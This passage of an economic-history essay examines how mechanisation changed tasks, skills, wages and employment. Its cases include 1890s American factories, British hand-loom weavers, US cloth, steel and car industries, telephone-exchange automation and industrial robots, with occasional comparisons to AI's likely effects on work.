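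The largest single difference that Atack and colleagues describe is in how producers got their lasts, the wooden forms around which shoemakers build shoes. The shoemaker traced each customer's feet and carved a pair of lasts, which took 54 minutes, or about 91 hours for 100 customers. The factory bought lasts in standard sizes from specialist suppliers, who turned them on lathes, and used them for thousands of pairs. Part of the saving therefore came from the suppliers' machines, and part from no longer fitting shoes to each customer's feet. Two records matched as the same good can thus describe goods that differ.

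Steam drove machines in 80 of the factory's 173 tasks, including trimming, nailing heels and polishing. Workers still cut out many of the parts with knives and scissors. Running the machines also took skill. Atack and colleagues quote a 1912 description of a trimming machine whose operator held the unfinished shoe upside down against a fast-moving blade, where a small slip would cut into the upper.

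Little of this was automation in the modern sense, because a person still did the task with a better tool, but it was usually a different person. A factory operative using a trimming machine replaced a shoemaker using a knife, so the shoemaker lost the work just as if the machine had run by itself.

### What happened to the tasks

Atack and colleagues sorted all the tasks by what happened to them in the move from hand to machine production. The table gives averages across the 610 products. The "new" tasks had no counterpart in hand production.

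| What happened | Share of hand tasks | Share of machine tasks | Share of these machine tasks using steam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task disappeared | 4.4% | – | – |
| Same task in both | 67.3% | 45.8% | 43.6% |
| One hand task split into several | 13.4% | 14.6% | 55.8% |
| Several hand tasks merged into one | 10.8% | 3.7% | 75.7% |
| Several hand tasks became several different ones | 4.0% | 2.4% | 59.3% |
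| New task | – | 33.4% | 36.0% |

Two-thirds of hand tasks survived as recognisably the same task, and very few disappeared. A third of the tasks in machine production were new, but many were brief, so the new tasks took only 15.8 per cent of working time.

Many of the new tasks came from running the factory rather than making the product. Engineers and the firemen who stoked the boilers accounted for 15 per cent of them. Supervising, inspecting, packing and finishing accounted for about 20 per cent. A shoemaker who makes the whole shoe knows whether it is good, but in a factory no single worker was responsible for the result, so somebody had to check it. All the new tasks together took less than a sixth of the time, so checking was far from the bottleneck that Catalini and colleagues expect it to become with AI.

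Total labour time fell about sevenfold. Atack and colleagues averaged the ratio of machine time to hand time across all the products and got 14 per cent. The gain was large, but much smaller than the 40-fold or 50-fold gain in musket stocks.

They argue that the new tasks raised demand for labour on balance, because these took 15.8 per cent of the time in machine production, while the vanished tasks had taken 3 per cent of the time in hand production. But machine production took far fewer hours in total, so the new tasks added fewer hours for the same output than the vanished ones had taken. Suppose a batch of goods took 100 hours by hand, 3 of them on tasks that later disappeared. By machine the batch took about 14 hours, about 2.2 of them on new tasks, which replaced only a small part of the 86 hours saved. These figures are rough, since they come from averages over very different goods,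 but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion is safe. Even with the new tasks, output had to grow about sevenfold to keep total hours from falling.

### How much of the gain came from steam

In *Mechanization Takes Command?*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022) tested whether the steam engine explained most of the time saved by machine production. They used 4,405 tasks, or small groups of tasks, that appear in both hand and machine production. They dropped every product whose hand producer had used any water or steam power, which left 551 products. On average, the machine version of a task took 17 per cent as long as the hand version.

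Only 55 per cent of the tasks on the machine side used steam or water power. The rest had no power source beyond the worker, but the estimates imply that they typically took about 30 per cent of the hand time, compared with about 11 per cent for tasks with steam or water power. Power accounts for about a third of the average gain, because only about half of the tasks used it and the others also became faster.

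Even that estimate may be too high, because factory owners presumably installed machines where they expected to save the most time, and the powered tasks might have sped up more anyway. Atack and colleagues addressed this using the task descriptions, most of which begin with a verb such as "cutting" or "overseeing". They gave an expert in the history of technology only a list of these verbs and asked which activities anyone in the world could have mechanised, at least to some extent, by 1900. The expert chose cutting, sewing and smoothing, but not overseeing, finishing or marking. The expert did not know which tasks the factories had mechanised, so the answers could not depend on how much time an owner hoped to save. When the researchers used only the differences in power use that the expert's answers predicted, the estimated share of the gain due to power fell to about a quarter.

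The margin of error on this second estimate includes the first. An earlier draft, *'Mechanization Takes Command'* (2020), used a larger sample, graded the verbs differently, and put the share at 30 to 33 per cent. A fair summary is that the share is between a quarter and a third, and all versions put it well below half.

The division of labour explains about another 16 per cent. Workers who repeat one task get faster at it, waste no time switching tools and can do whatever they are best at. Differences in the age of the records explain 9.5 per cent, which suggests that hand producers had also improved over the century. Large production runs and shorter working days each explain between 2 and 3 per cent. Unlike the estimate for power, these figures are only correlations. About a third of the gain remains unexplained.

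Atack, Margo and Rhode (2014), in *The Division of Labor and Economies of Scale in Late Nineteenth Century American Manufacturing*, found that the division of labour began as soon as a workshop took on a second worker. Larger establishments needed less time per unit of output, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of tasks and how many of them the average worker did. Carollo, Cohen and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Adam Smith and the Division of Labor*, also linked the division of labour to higher manufacturing productivity, using separate data on American occupations from 1860 to 1940.

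These results matter for judging any new technology. A company that bought a steam engine without reorganising the work would probably have gained much less than the sevenfold average, so its experience would have been a poor guide to what steam-powered factories could do.

### Skill and pay

Shoemakers knew every step of their trade, while factory operatives could learn one or two steps on the job. Atack, Margo and Rhode, in *De-skilling*, measured this change by sorting the 1,703 job titles in Wright's tables into four levels of skill. Skilled workers did about 44 per cent of the matched tasks in hand production and about 13 per cent in machine production, where semi-skilled operatives did most of the rest. When tasks are weighted by the time they took, the fall is smaller, from 37 to 16 per cent.

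In 36 per cent of the tasks, less skilled workers did more of the work than before. Operatives nearly always took over a task entirely or not at all. Machines may not be the whole explanation, because skilled manual workers also lost ground in the tasks that factories still did without power. Their share fell from 42 to 18 per cent in those tasks and from 44 to 8 per cent in powered ones.

Using the same expert's list of verbs, Atack and colleagues attribute only 16 per cent of the loss of skill to mechanisation and about 45 per cent to the division of labour. The average worker did 49 per cent of the tasks in a hand workshop and 9 per cent in a factory. Again, the estimate for the division of labour is a correlation. The two causes also overlap, since a powered machine often made a task easier to learn, and so cheaper to give to a separate worker.

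Pay also became more unequal. *Wage Inequality in American Manufacturing, 1820–1940* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2025) found that the spread of wages across the tasks needed to make a product was about twice as wide in machine production as in hand production. A shoemaker who works alone earns the same for an hour of sorting leather as for an hour of difficult stitching, whereas a factory can pay less for sorting than for stitching. One person did every task, leaving no wage spread, in 27 per cent of hand workshops but only 1 per cent of machine producers. The division of labour accounts for roughly 70 per cent of the extra inequality and mechanisation for about 30 per cent. The true gap in inequality between workshops and factories was probably larger, because the tables leave out managers and clerks, who were better paid than production workers.

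The factory therefore changed work in a way that the task model leaves out. In the model, the same worker could do the tasks that remain after automation, but in the 1890s a different worker usually did them. Total demand for labour could rise while a trained shoemaker's skill lost its value.

### Why AI might affect specialisation differently

Steam-powered factories rewarded narrow skills. Atack and colleagues argue that for decades it made sense for a manufacturing worker to master one or two tasks, since they were quick to learn and led to a fairly secure and well-paid job. They suspect that robots and AI have changed this. If a machine could take over any particular job, a worker may be safer with several unrelated skills. They also suggest that AI could make it cheaper to reassign tasks among workers, so firms might reorganise jobs more often. They offered these ideas as speculation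 in 2019, before language models came into general use.

A production model borrowed from the economists Thomas Chaney and Ralph Ossa helps show what the argument depends on. In it, each worker has a core skill and becomes less productive at tasks further away from it. A firm can train more workers and give each a narrow range of tasks, or train fewer and give each a wider range. When training gets cheaper, narrow jobs become more attractive. Steam-powered machines made training cheaper because most people could learn to run a machine faster than they could learn the equivalent hand skill.

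The model predicts that AI will make jobs even narrower if it mainly makes single tasks quicker to learn. Jobs should get broader if AI mainly helps people with tasks far from their core skill, as when a designer uses it to write code, because one person can then cover more of the process. Wright's data cannot show which effect will be stronger.

### What labour time leaves out

Wright's agents did not choose products or producers at random, and they wanted the best factories. Atack and colleagues tested how far this distorts the results by comparing the gain in matched tasks with the growth of American manufacturing as a whole. If all of manufacturing had moved from the hand times to the machine times over the nineteenth century, output per worker would have grown by 1.8 per cent a year. They roughly estimate that it actually grew by 1.5 per cent. Over a hundred years, output per worker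 would rise to about 4.4 times its starting level at the estimated actual rate and nearly 6 times at the matched-task rate, so Wright's study exaggerates the typical gain, but not wildly.

A more serious gap for the claim that machines lower costs is that the study recorded little besides labour costs. It has no figures for machines, buildings, fuel or materials, or for the prices of the goods. Suppose a hand-made article cost $100, of which $70 was labour and $30 was materials. If labour costs fell sevenfold, to $10, the article would cost $40 plus the factory's spending on machinery, coal and management. If that spending came to $10 per article, the total cost would halve. If it came to $60, there would be no saving. Factories drove many hand producers out of business, which suggests that factory production was usually cheaper, but the study lacks the data to show by how much.

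Office work is nearly absent too. White-collar workers did less than 1 per cent of the matched tasks, because the agents recorded production and most clerks and managers worked away from the shop floor. Factories needed more of these workers as they grew, so leaving them out makes factory goods look cheaper than they were and hides some of the new work that factories created.

The study's design also excluded entirely new goods. Bicycles were very popular by the 1890s, but Wright left them out because nobody had ever made them by hand, so there was nothing to compare. The study can therefore be used to count new tasks in making old products, such as tending a boiler in a shoe factory, but not to measure work on products that machines made possible.

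The study also does not measure employment. Wright's staff recorded how many workers were needed to make a fixed quantity of goods, but the number of people with jobs depended on how much the public bought. Other sources show that manufacturing employed less than 5 per cent of American workers in 1800 and between 15 and 20 per cent in 1900. Atack and colleagues attribute the increase to higher productivity, which is plausible, although railways, immigration and population growth also enlarged the market for factory goods. Total manufacturing employment can rise while particular trades collapse. Village blacksmiths, who in 1850 still made goods ranging from pots to ploughs, lost that work to specialised factories. Some turned to repairs and others closed, and by the end of the century the manufacturing census had stopped counting blacksmithing as an industry.

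## Two centuries of industry records: cloth, steel and cars

Wright's study did not measure employment, and the best evidence on it comes from long records of single industries. Cotton has the longest record. In Britain, mechanisation first made hand weavers prosperous, but within a generation most were poor. In the United States, cotton jobs grew alongside productivity for about a century before they began to decline.

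### Cheap yarn and well-paid weavers

Spinners twist raw cotton into yarn, and weavers turn the yarn into cloth. According to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century. Samuel Crompton's spinning machine, the mule, cut this to 2,000 hours around 1780. Larger mules cut it to 1,000 hours by about 1790, and power-assisted mules to 300 by about 1795.

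Cotton grew from about 1 per cent of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 per cent in 1811–13, and from 6 to 42 per cent of exports by the mid-1810s. Raw cotton imports rose from 26 million pounds a year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. Mills competed fiercely, and much of their cost savings reached buyers as cheaper yarn and cloth.

People still wove all that yarn on hand looms, mostly at home. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) puts the number of hand-loom weavers at 37,000 in 1780, 95,000 in 1792 and 240,000 in 1820. The early counts are rough, but the increase is not in doubt. In 1768 a weaver earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. From 1793 to 1817 weavers earned on average about a third more than a labourer, which was 93 per cent more than the 1768 ratio would have given them.

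The spinners who lost their work were mostly women working at home, and many took up weaving, which was easy to learn and needed little equipment. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but made no further attempts to stop them. The historians John and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought this experience led many economists of the day to expect every new machine to cause as little hardship.

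### The power loom

Edmund Cartwright patented a mechanical loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on it without commercial success. William Horrocks of Stockport patented a better one in 1802. It averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. It could still compete because it ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and the women who operated it earned less than hand weavers. A new machine for preparing the yarn also let one worker and an assistant run two looms.

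Allen calculates that a 29-yard piece of standard cloth cost 300 pence when woven by hand in 1800–17. To match that price, a power loom had to make 33 passes a minute, so Horrocks's loom was only just good enough. If weavers had still earned 70 per cent of a labourer's wage, hand-woven cloth would have cost 245 pence, and a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute, a speed no loom reached until about 1820. The boom in spinning raised weavers' pay, which made it worthwhile to replace them with a mediocre machine, or what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a so-so technology.

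Power looms could weave linen with minor changes, but Irish weavers still made it by hand in the 1840s because they earned only about a shilling a day. The Famine then killed or drove out much of the workforce, wages rose in the 1850s, and power looms spread.

British hand-loom weavers earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Cotton factory workers' weekly pay stayed at about 120 pence from 1806 to 1820. In 1835 a parliamentary committee worked out how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly pay could buy. The average across the four foods fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds in 1818–25.

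Power looms seem to have spread too late to explain the whole collapse in hand weavers' pay, although many accounts blame them for it. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, when it still had 240,000 hand-loom weavers. By Allen's figures, a power loom in 1820 was about as fast as a good hand weaver and ran for less than twice as many hours a week, so all the power looms together did the work of about 25,000 good weavers, roughly a tenth of the trade. MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* nevertheless attributes the fall in pay to the spread of power looms between 1800 and 1820. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* says one power loom produced as much as 10 to 20 hand weavers, which is hard to reconcile with Allen's speeds.

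Handloom weavers' pay fell by 59 per cent between 1806 and 1820, before power looms were common. More likely causes of this early fall are the end of the wartime boom in 1815 and the steady flow of people into an easily learned trade, which gained 56,000 weavers over those 14 years. The power loom better explains why pay never recovered. Roberts's improved loom appeared in 1822, Britain had at least 100,000 power looms by 1833, and the share of cotton cloth woven by power rose from 5 per cent around 1815 to 95 per cent around 1845.

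Weavers were slow to leave the trade. Many valued their independence and disliked factory discipline, and they had few other jobs to go to. Cotton factories did not expand quickly until the 1820s, and they preferred to hire women and children. Coal miners in Lancashire earned about the same in 1822 as in 1800. Many weavers responded to lower rates by working longer, which added more cloth to the market.

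### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, published his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1817 without mentioning that machinery might harm workers. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". He conceded in a new chapter of the third edition, in 1821, that what raises a country's net income can also "render the population redundant, and deteriorate the condition of the labourer".

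Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers changed Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on poor relief, where he heard a great deal about people who could not live on their wages. That August, soldiers broke up a huge demonstration in Manchester in the Peterloo Massacre, which many people connected with the weavers' distress. Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation is plausible but unproven. Ricardo had rejected an argument like the new chapter's when the economist John Barton put it to him in 1817, and he may simply have reconsidered it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues also read the chapter as more optimistic about the long run, because higher productivity would lead to more saving and eventually more demand for labour.

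Spinners displaced by machines could move to weaving, where cheap yarn had created a shortage of workers. Displaced weavers could not move to spinning, because machines already did it. Cheaper cloth also did little to raise demand for other goods, since households spent only a small part of their income on clothing. The railways began to create new kinds of work in the 1830s, but Acemoglu and Johnson think such work became widespread only after about 1850. By the same reasoning, a programmer whose coding AI takes over can move to checking code only while people are still better than AI at checking it.

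Acemoglu and Johnson add a political cause for low wages. Fewer than 10 per cent of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, while factory owners reportedly agreed not to hire people who had left a neighbouring mill. Weak bargaining power probably held wages down, but its effect is hard to separate from that of new tasks, because these spread in the same decades of the nineteenth century as trade unions and voting rights.

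### How long wages stagnated

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, finds that average wages across the British economy barely rose while the weavers' wages fell. Output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by 12 per cent. If wages had kept up with output, workers in 1840 would have earned about 30 per cent more. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits rose from 20 to over 40 per cent. From 1840 to 1900 real wages rose faster than output per worker, by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described it in 1845.

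Allen's explanation is that the new technology needed a lot of capital, which was scarce. The return on capital rose from about 10 per cent to over 20, and owners invested much of their profit. Once there was enough capital, wages grew with productivity. Other historians blame events outside industry, such as bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports and kept food expensive until 1846.

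If Allen is right, wages catch up once investment does, though this took Britain about two generations. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, the recovery depended on new tasks and on workers being able to claim some of the gains, neither of which is guaranteed.

Economists also dispute the size of the pause. Gregory Clark, the leading optimist, estimates that real wages rose by 51 per cent between 1815 and 1851, while Allen estimates 25 per cent and Charles Feinstein 21 per cent. Their figures for money wages are nearly identical, so they disagree almost entirely about prices, and much of that disagreement is about bread. Feinstein assumed that working families spent about 30 per cent of their budget on bread and flour. Clark at first assumed 18.5 per cent, partly because he used a political pamphlet from 1734, and later raised the figure.

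Clark also infers the price of bread from the price of wheat, because he suspects that the quality of loaves changed. Allen uses recorded prices for a standard loaf whose quality the law defined. Allen's evidence seems stronger because it is direct, and Acemoglu and Johnson also prefer it. The choice matters mainly for the years after 1815. The competing estimates show stagnant real wages before then, and researchers widely agree that real wages grew steadily from the later 1830s. Weavers' real pay collapses whichever prices are used.

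### Cloth, steel and cars in the United States

The American records run longer and include the decline as well as the growth. In *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, Bessen collected figures on the yards of cloth, tons of steel and number of vehicles that US industry produced, and the hours its production workers worked. He used them to test his theory that demand becomes less sensitive to price as a product gets cheaper.

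| | Cotton cloth | Steel | Cars and trucks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly growth in output per hour | 2.9% (1820–1995) | 2.4% (1860–1982) | 1.4% (1910–2007) |
| Price elasticity at the start | 2.13 (1810) | 3.49 (1860) | 6.77 (1910) |
| Price elasticity at the end | 0.02 (1995) | 0.16 (1982) | 0.15 (2007) |

In the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold and consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. A weaver in 1902 ran seven or eight power looms at once and made over 25 times as much cloth an hour as a weaver in 1802. Some of this gain came from better machines, but Bessen attributes much of the labour saved to what weavers had learned.

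Between 1810 and 2011, output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold, and the inflation-adjusted price of cloth fell roughly a thousandfold. In steel, output per hour rose more than 100-fold between 1860 and 2011, and the price fell by a similar factor. Bessen has no comparable price for cars, because the official index adjusts for improvements in quality, so he uses output per hour instead.

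Bessen notes that the average American adult had one set of clothes in the early nineteenth century. By the middle of the twentieth, most people had full closets, and cheaper cloth no longer led them to buy much more. His fitted curves level off at about 133 yards of cloth and 0.68 tons of steel per person a year. Output per hour kept rising after that, so employment fell. Mills making broadwoven cloth, the ordinary woven fabric used for clothes and sheets, employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. The number in primary steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000.

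The same steady growth in output per hour accompanied rising employment in one century and falling employment in the next. This suggests that faster automation is not necessarily worse for jobs in an industry. In Bessen's model, faster growth in output per hour speeds up job growth when the elasticity of demand is above 1 and job losses when it is below 1.

The fit is impressive but is weaker evidence than it seems, because output per hour grew so steadily that it closely tracked the calendar year. When Bessen used only the calendar year to predict consumption per head, the results closely matched those based on output per hour, with correlations of 0.97 for cloth, 0.99 for steel and 0.75 for cars. He ran this check to show that swings in demand were not distorting his predictions. The match also means that the data cannot easily separate the effect of falling prices from that of anything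 else that changed gradually, such as rising incomes. American income per head grew about 30-fold between 1810 and 2011, which must explain some of the growth in cloth sales.

### How much of the decline came from trade

Imports also reduced employment in cloth and steel, and a rough calculation suggests by how much. The US population grew by almost 80 per cent between 1958 and 2011. If each person had bought the same amount of American cloth throughout, and output per hour had grown at its long-run rate of 2.9 per cent a year, the industry would have needed about 117,000 production workers in 2011. Technology and flat demand per person would have removed about 60 per cent of the jobs, but 95 per cent disappeared. The same calculation for steel gives about 250,000 workers, but the industry had only 100,000.

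Bessen's predictions for cloth match employment well until 1995 but are too high after that, when imported clothing took about a third of the American market. Imports probably explain most of the gap. His measure of consumption includes imported cloth but not the cloth in imported clothing, so it cannot show how much cloth Americans consumed after 1995.

The evidence for steel is less clear. His predictions fail after 1982, when imports of machinery and other metal products were rising. But output per hour in steel also grew faster from the 1970s, probably because small mills that melt scrap replaced blast furnaces. Aluminium replaced steel in some cars and cans.

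Trade and technology are also hard to separate in the figures. Bessen's predictions of employment already allow for direct imports of cloth and steel, so a good fit does not show that technology caused all the job losses. Imports can also raise measured productivity by forcing the least efficient mills to close. Robert Rowthorn and Ramana Ramaswamy, whose 1999 study Bessen cites, attributed most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. That seems right up to about 1980, but the final collapse of American cloth jobs was due much more to trade.

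### How far three industries generalise

Cloth, steel and cars were among the most successful products of their time, and Bessen acknowledges that not every industry grew this way. In American farming, output per hour in corn, oats and wheat grew by about 2.5 per cent a year between the mid-nineteenth century and the early twentieth, nearly as fast as in cotton textiles, but farming's share of employment fell. Demand for food is more limited than demand for clothes, because people can only eat so much.

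Some of the growth also came at the expense of other producers. Early cotton cloth replaced cloth that families made at home, and cars replaced horse-drawn vehicles. American output of carriages and buggies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921. Jobs in car factories therefore overstate the jobs that cars added to the economy, at least before counting work on the garages, roads and oil wells that cars required.

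The pattern of rise and decline appears in manufacturing as a whole, according to other studies that Bessen cites. The evidence from computers is weaker. He compared industries between 1984 and 2007 and found that greater computer use was associated with worse growth in hours worked in manufacturing than in other industries, as one would expect if demand for manufactured goods was closer to saturation. But his estimates of the effect outside manufacturing range from a loss of 2.2 percentage points of annual growth to a gain of 2.5, depending on the method.

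All three industries also kept people in the production process. In *AI and Jobs*, Bessen (2018) traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 census to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. Others disappeared for lack of demand, as boarding-house keepers did, or because a new technology made the service obsolete, as with telegraph operators. This supports his view that automation has usually been partial. He limited his forecast for AI to 10 or 20 years because AI might later replace whole occupations. That caution looks wise, given that AI agents already complete some tasks without a person.

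### What industry totals hide

Bessen's series count jobs but do not follow the people who held them. The British cotton records, which count hand-loom weavers and factory workers separately, show how much can change without appearing in a total. The figures are in thousands.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Factory workers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1788 | 108 | 60 | 168 |
| 1806 | 184 | 90 | 274 |
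| 1820 | 240 | 126 | 366 |
| 1831 | 240 | 187 | 427 |
| 1850 | 40 | 331 | 371 |
| 1862 | 3 | 452 | 455 |

Between 1820 and 1862 total employment in cotton grew by 24 per cent, while hand weaving, which had employed 240,000 people, all but disappeared. The totals for those two years alone would therefore give the impression that mechanisation had been good for cotton workers. Most early factory workers were women and children, so the typical new worker was not a displaced weaver, although many weavers' children must have gone into the mills.

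Employment totals also don't measure pay. From 1806 to 1820, employment in the industry grew by a third while its average weekly wage fell from 200 to 108 pence. Even factory workers' real pay rose little between about 1820 and 1850. A hand-loom weaver who started at 20 in 1800, when the trade paid well, would have been 50 when weekly earnings had fallen to 75 pence and 70 when factory wages began to improve.

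## Places and firms that automated at different times: telephone exchanges and robots

Between 1920 and 1930 American telephone companies installed automatic exchanges in many cities, yet the number of operators they employed rose from 135,000 to 182,000. The telephone network was growing fast, however, and it is impossible to tell from the national total whether the companies would have hired even more operators without the machines. The long records for cotton and steel have the same weakness.

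Because towns automated their telephone exchanges at different times, researchers can separate the effect of automation from that of other changes. Lawrence, a mill town in Massachusetts, switched to automatic exchanges in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. Comparing the change in one town with the change in the other removes the effect of anything that affected both equally, such as a national slump. For example, if operators held 4 per cent of young women's jobs in both towns in 1920, but 1.5 per cent in Lawrence and 3.5 per cent in Lowell by 1930, Lowell's fall of 0.5 points would be the best guide to what would have happened in Lawrence anyway. The other 2 points of Lawrence's 2.5-point fall would be the effect of the exchange.

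Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two towns would otherwise have changed in the same way. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the towns were changing in the same way before the first one automated.

### What happened to the operators

Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In an automatic exchange, the caller's dial sent electrical pulses that set the switches. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the final changeover took a few minutes. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the largest employer in the United States in the early 1920s, and operators made up about half its workforce. As many as 40 per cent of operators left each year, so about one in seven white, American-born women born around 1900 probably did the job at some point.

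*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the changeovers, and combines these dates with complete census records from 1910 to 1940. It focuses on about 2,850 cities with at most 100,000 people, which usually switched all at once, and 261 of them had switched by 1940. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so the researchers allowed for different trends in large and small cities. With that adjustment, young women's employment followed the same trend before the changeovers in cities that switched and cities that did not.

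After a city automated its telephone exchanges, the number of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, quote this as the fall in all operators, but the total fell by nearly half, according to Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Companies still needed people for the harder work of handling long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and they preferred older, more experienced operators for it.

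Following individual operators was harder, because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them through family trees that amateur genealogists had compiled online. They compared operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, in cities that switched and cities that did not. Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, about a third below the usual rate. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still had jobs were 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

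These averages may look mild, partly because fewer than half of the women in the sample were still working ten years later, with or without a new exchange. Women who had made operating a career lost more. A 1933 government survey covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had jobs elsewhere, many at lower pay after a period of unemployment. The other 27 were apparently not working.

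### The women who came next

Young women who reached working age after the changeover did better. Among employed women aged 16 to 25, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists, stenographers and secretaries rose by 0.5 points. Secretarial jobs paid about as well as operating a switchboard, but restaurant jobs paid less. Teenagers moved mostly into restaurants, and their occupations paid about 2 per cent less on average.

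The share of all young women who worked changed by only 0.03 percentage points. This is the main evidence that the local economy replaced the lost jobs, but it is imprecise. The margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, and the lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 points, so the data favour a full recovery but do not quite exclude no recovery at all. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no effect in larger cities or among women aged 26 to 35, which makes a recovery more believable. Their wage data are weaker and are consistent with a rise or fall of 10 per cent.

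Most of the extra typists and secretaries worked in industries that had not previously employed any in that city. A doctor might, for example, hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Cheaper telephone service cannot explain the recovery, because companies usually raised their rates when they switched, and automatic dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. Jobs maintaining the new equipment cannot explain it either, because the technicians were nearly all men. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer needed. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, this is a reinstatement effect without much of a productivity effect.

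This supports the claim that automation leads to new work, but only if "new" is defined loosely. Stenographers already existed, and taking notes was an old task in a new setting. Office work was also expanding across the country, so young women could find other jobs. But in the cities that the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the changeover, and the recovery seems to have been weaker in cities dominated by manufacturing, which hired mostly men.

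### Why AT&T took until 1978

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange, on an island off California, in 1978. The company's early trials of automatic switching showed no real saving. According to the Richmond Fed, AT&T's managers also thought that human operators gave more flexible service than machines could, and that dialling pushed work onto the customer.

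Automating telephone exchanges became more worthwhile as networks grew. A city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, so operators had to learn more of the switchboard and pass calls through more hands. Each extra subscriber made manual service more expensive. Small towns did not have this problem and had little to gain from a machine. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's data had at least partly automated, compared with 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 per cent of smaller ones.

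Connecting calls was also tied to almost everything else AT&T did. Operators timed calls and wrote the tickets for billing. Callers asked for an exchange by name, which they could not do with a ten-digit dial until letters were added next to the numbers. The company needed new handsets, directories and sometimes buildings, and it had to teach the public to dial. As with steam in the 1890s, the machine was only part of the change. If a company's call staff also issue refunds and update accounts, it may likewise find that answering customers' questions is easier to automate than the rest of their work.

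Monopoly regulation may not explain AT&T's delay, because regulators let the company raise rates to pay for new equipment, which gave it a reason to invest. Britain and Australia took just as long to automate, from 1912 to 1976 and from 1912 to 1991. But their telephone services were state-run, so the comparison does not show how fast competing companies would have moved.

### Robots and local jobs

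An industrial robot is a machine that needs no operator and can be reprogrammed for several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and assembly. From 1993 to 2007 the number in the United States roughly quadrupled, adding about one robot per thousand workers. The available data count robots by country and industry, so they don't show exactly which towns received them. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. If carmakers added 80 robots per thousand workers and other employers added none, an area with a tenth of its jobs in car plants would have an exposure of 8 robots per thousand workers.

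Acemoglu and Restrepo did this for 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. A struggling American industry might buy robots and cut jobs for the same reason. To avoid mistaking this for an effect of robots, they used the pace at which the same industries adopted robots in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. Their study compares places by how exposed they were to robots, while the telephone study compares places by when they switched.

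One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and hourly wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with less exposed areas. No group of occupations clearly gained. The losses extended beyond factories to shops and construction, probably because people who lost work or pay spent less locally.

Areas exposed to robots were not already doing worse between 1970 and 1990. The result holds without Detroit, the most exposed area, and after allowing for Chinese imports. But robots spread in the same years as many other changes, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from telephone exchanges, which each changed over on a known day.

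The loss of six jobs per robot is a local estimate. The rest of the country gains from cheaper goods and from the profits of firms that use robots. When Acemoglu and Restrepo added these gains using a model of trade between areas, the estimated loss fell to about 3.3 jobs per robot, or two fewer people in work per thousand. This estimate depends on the model as well as the data. When they extended the period to 2014, the local effect on employment was 40 per cent smaller and the effect on wages 40 per cent larger. They suggest that some jobs may have returned as wages fell.

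Studies elsewhere are more favourable. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and lowered the prices of the industries' products. Total employment did not fall significantly, but low-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work. Comparisons between industries miss some effects on the surrounding area, such as the lost sales in American shops.

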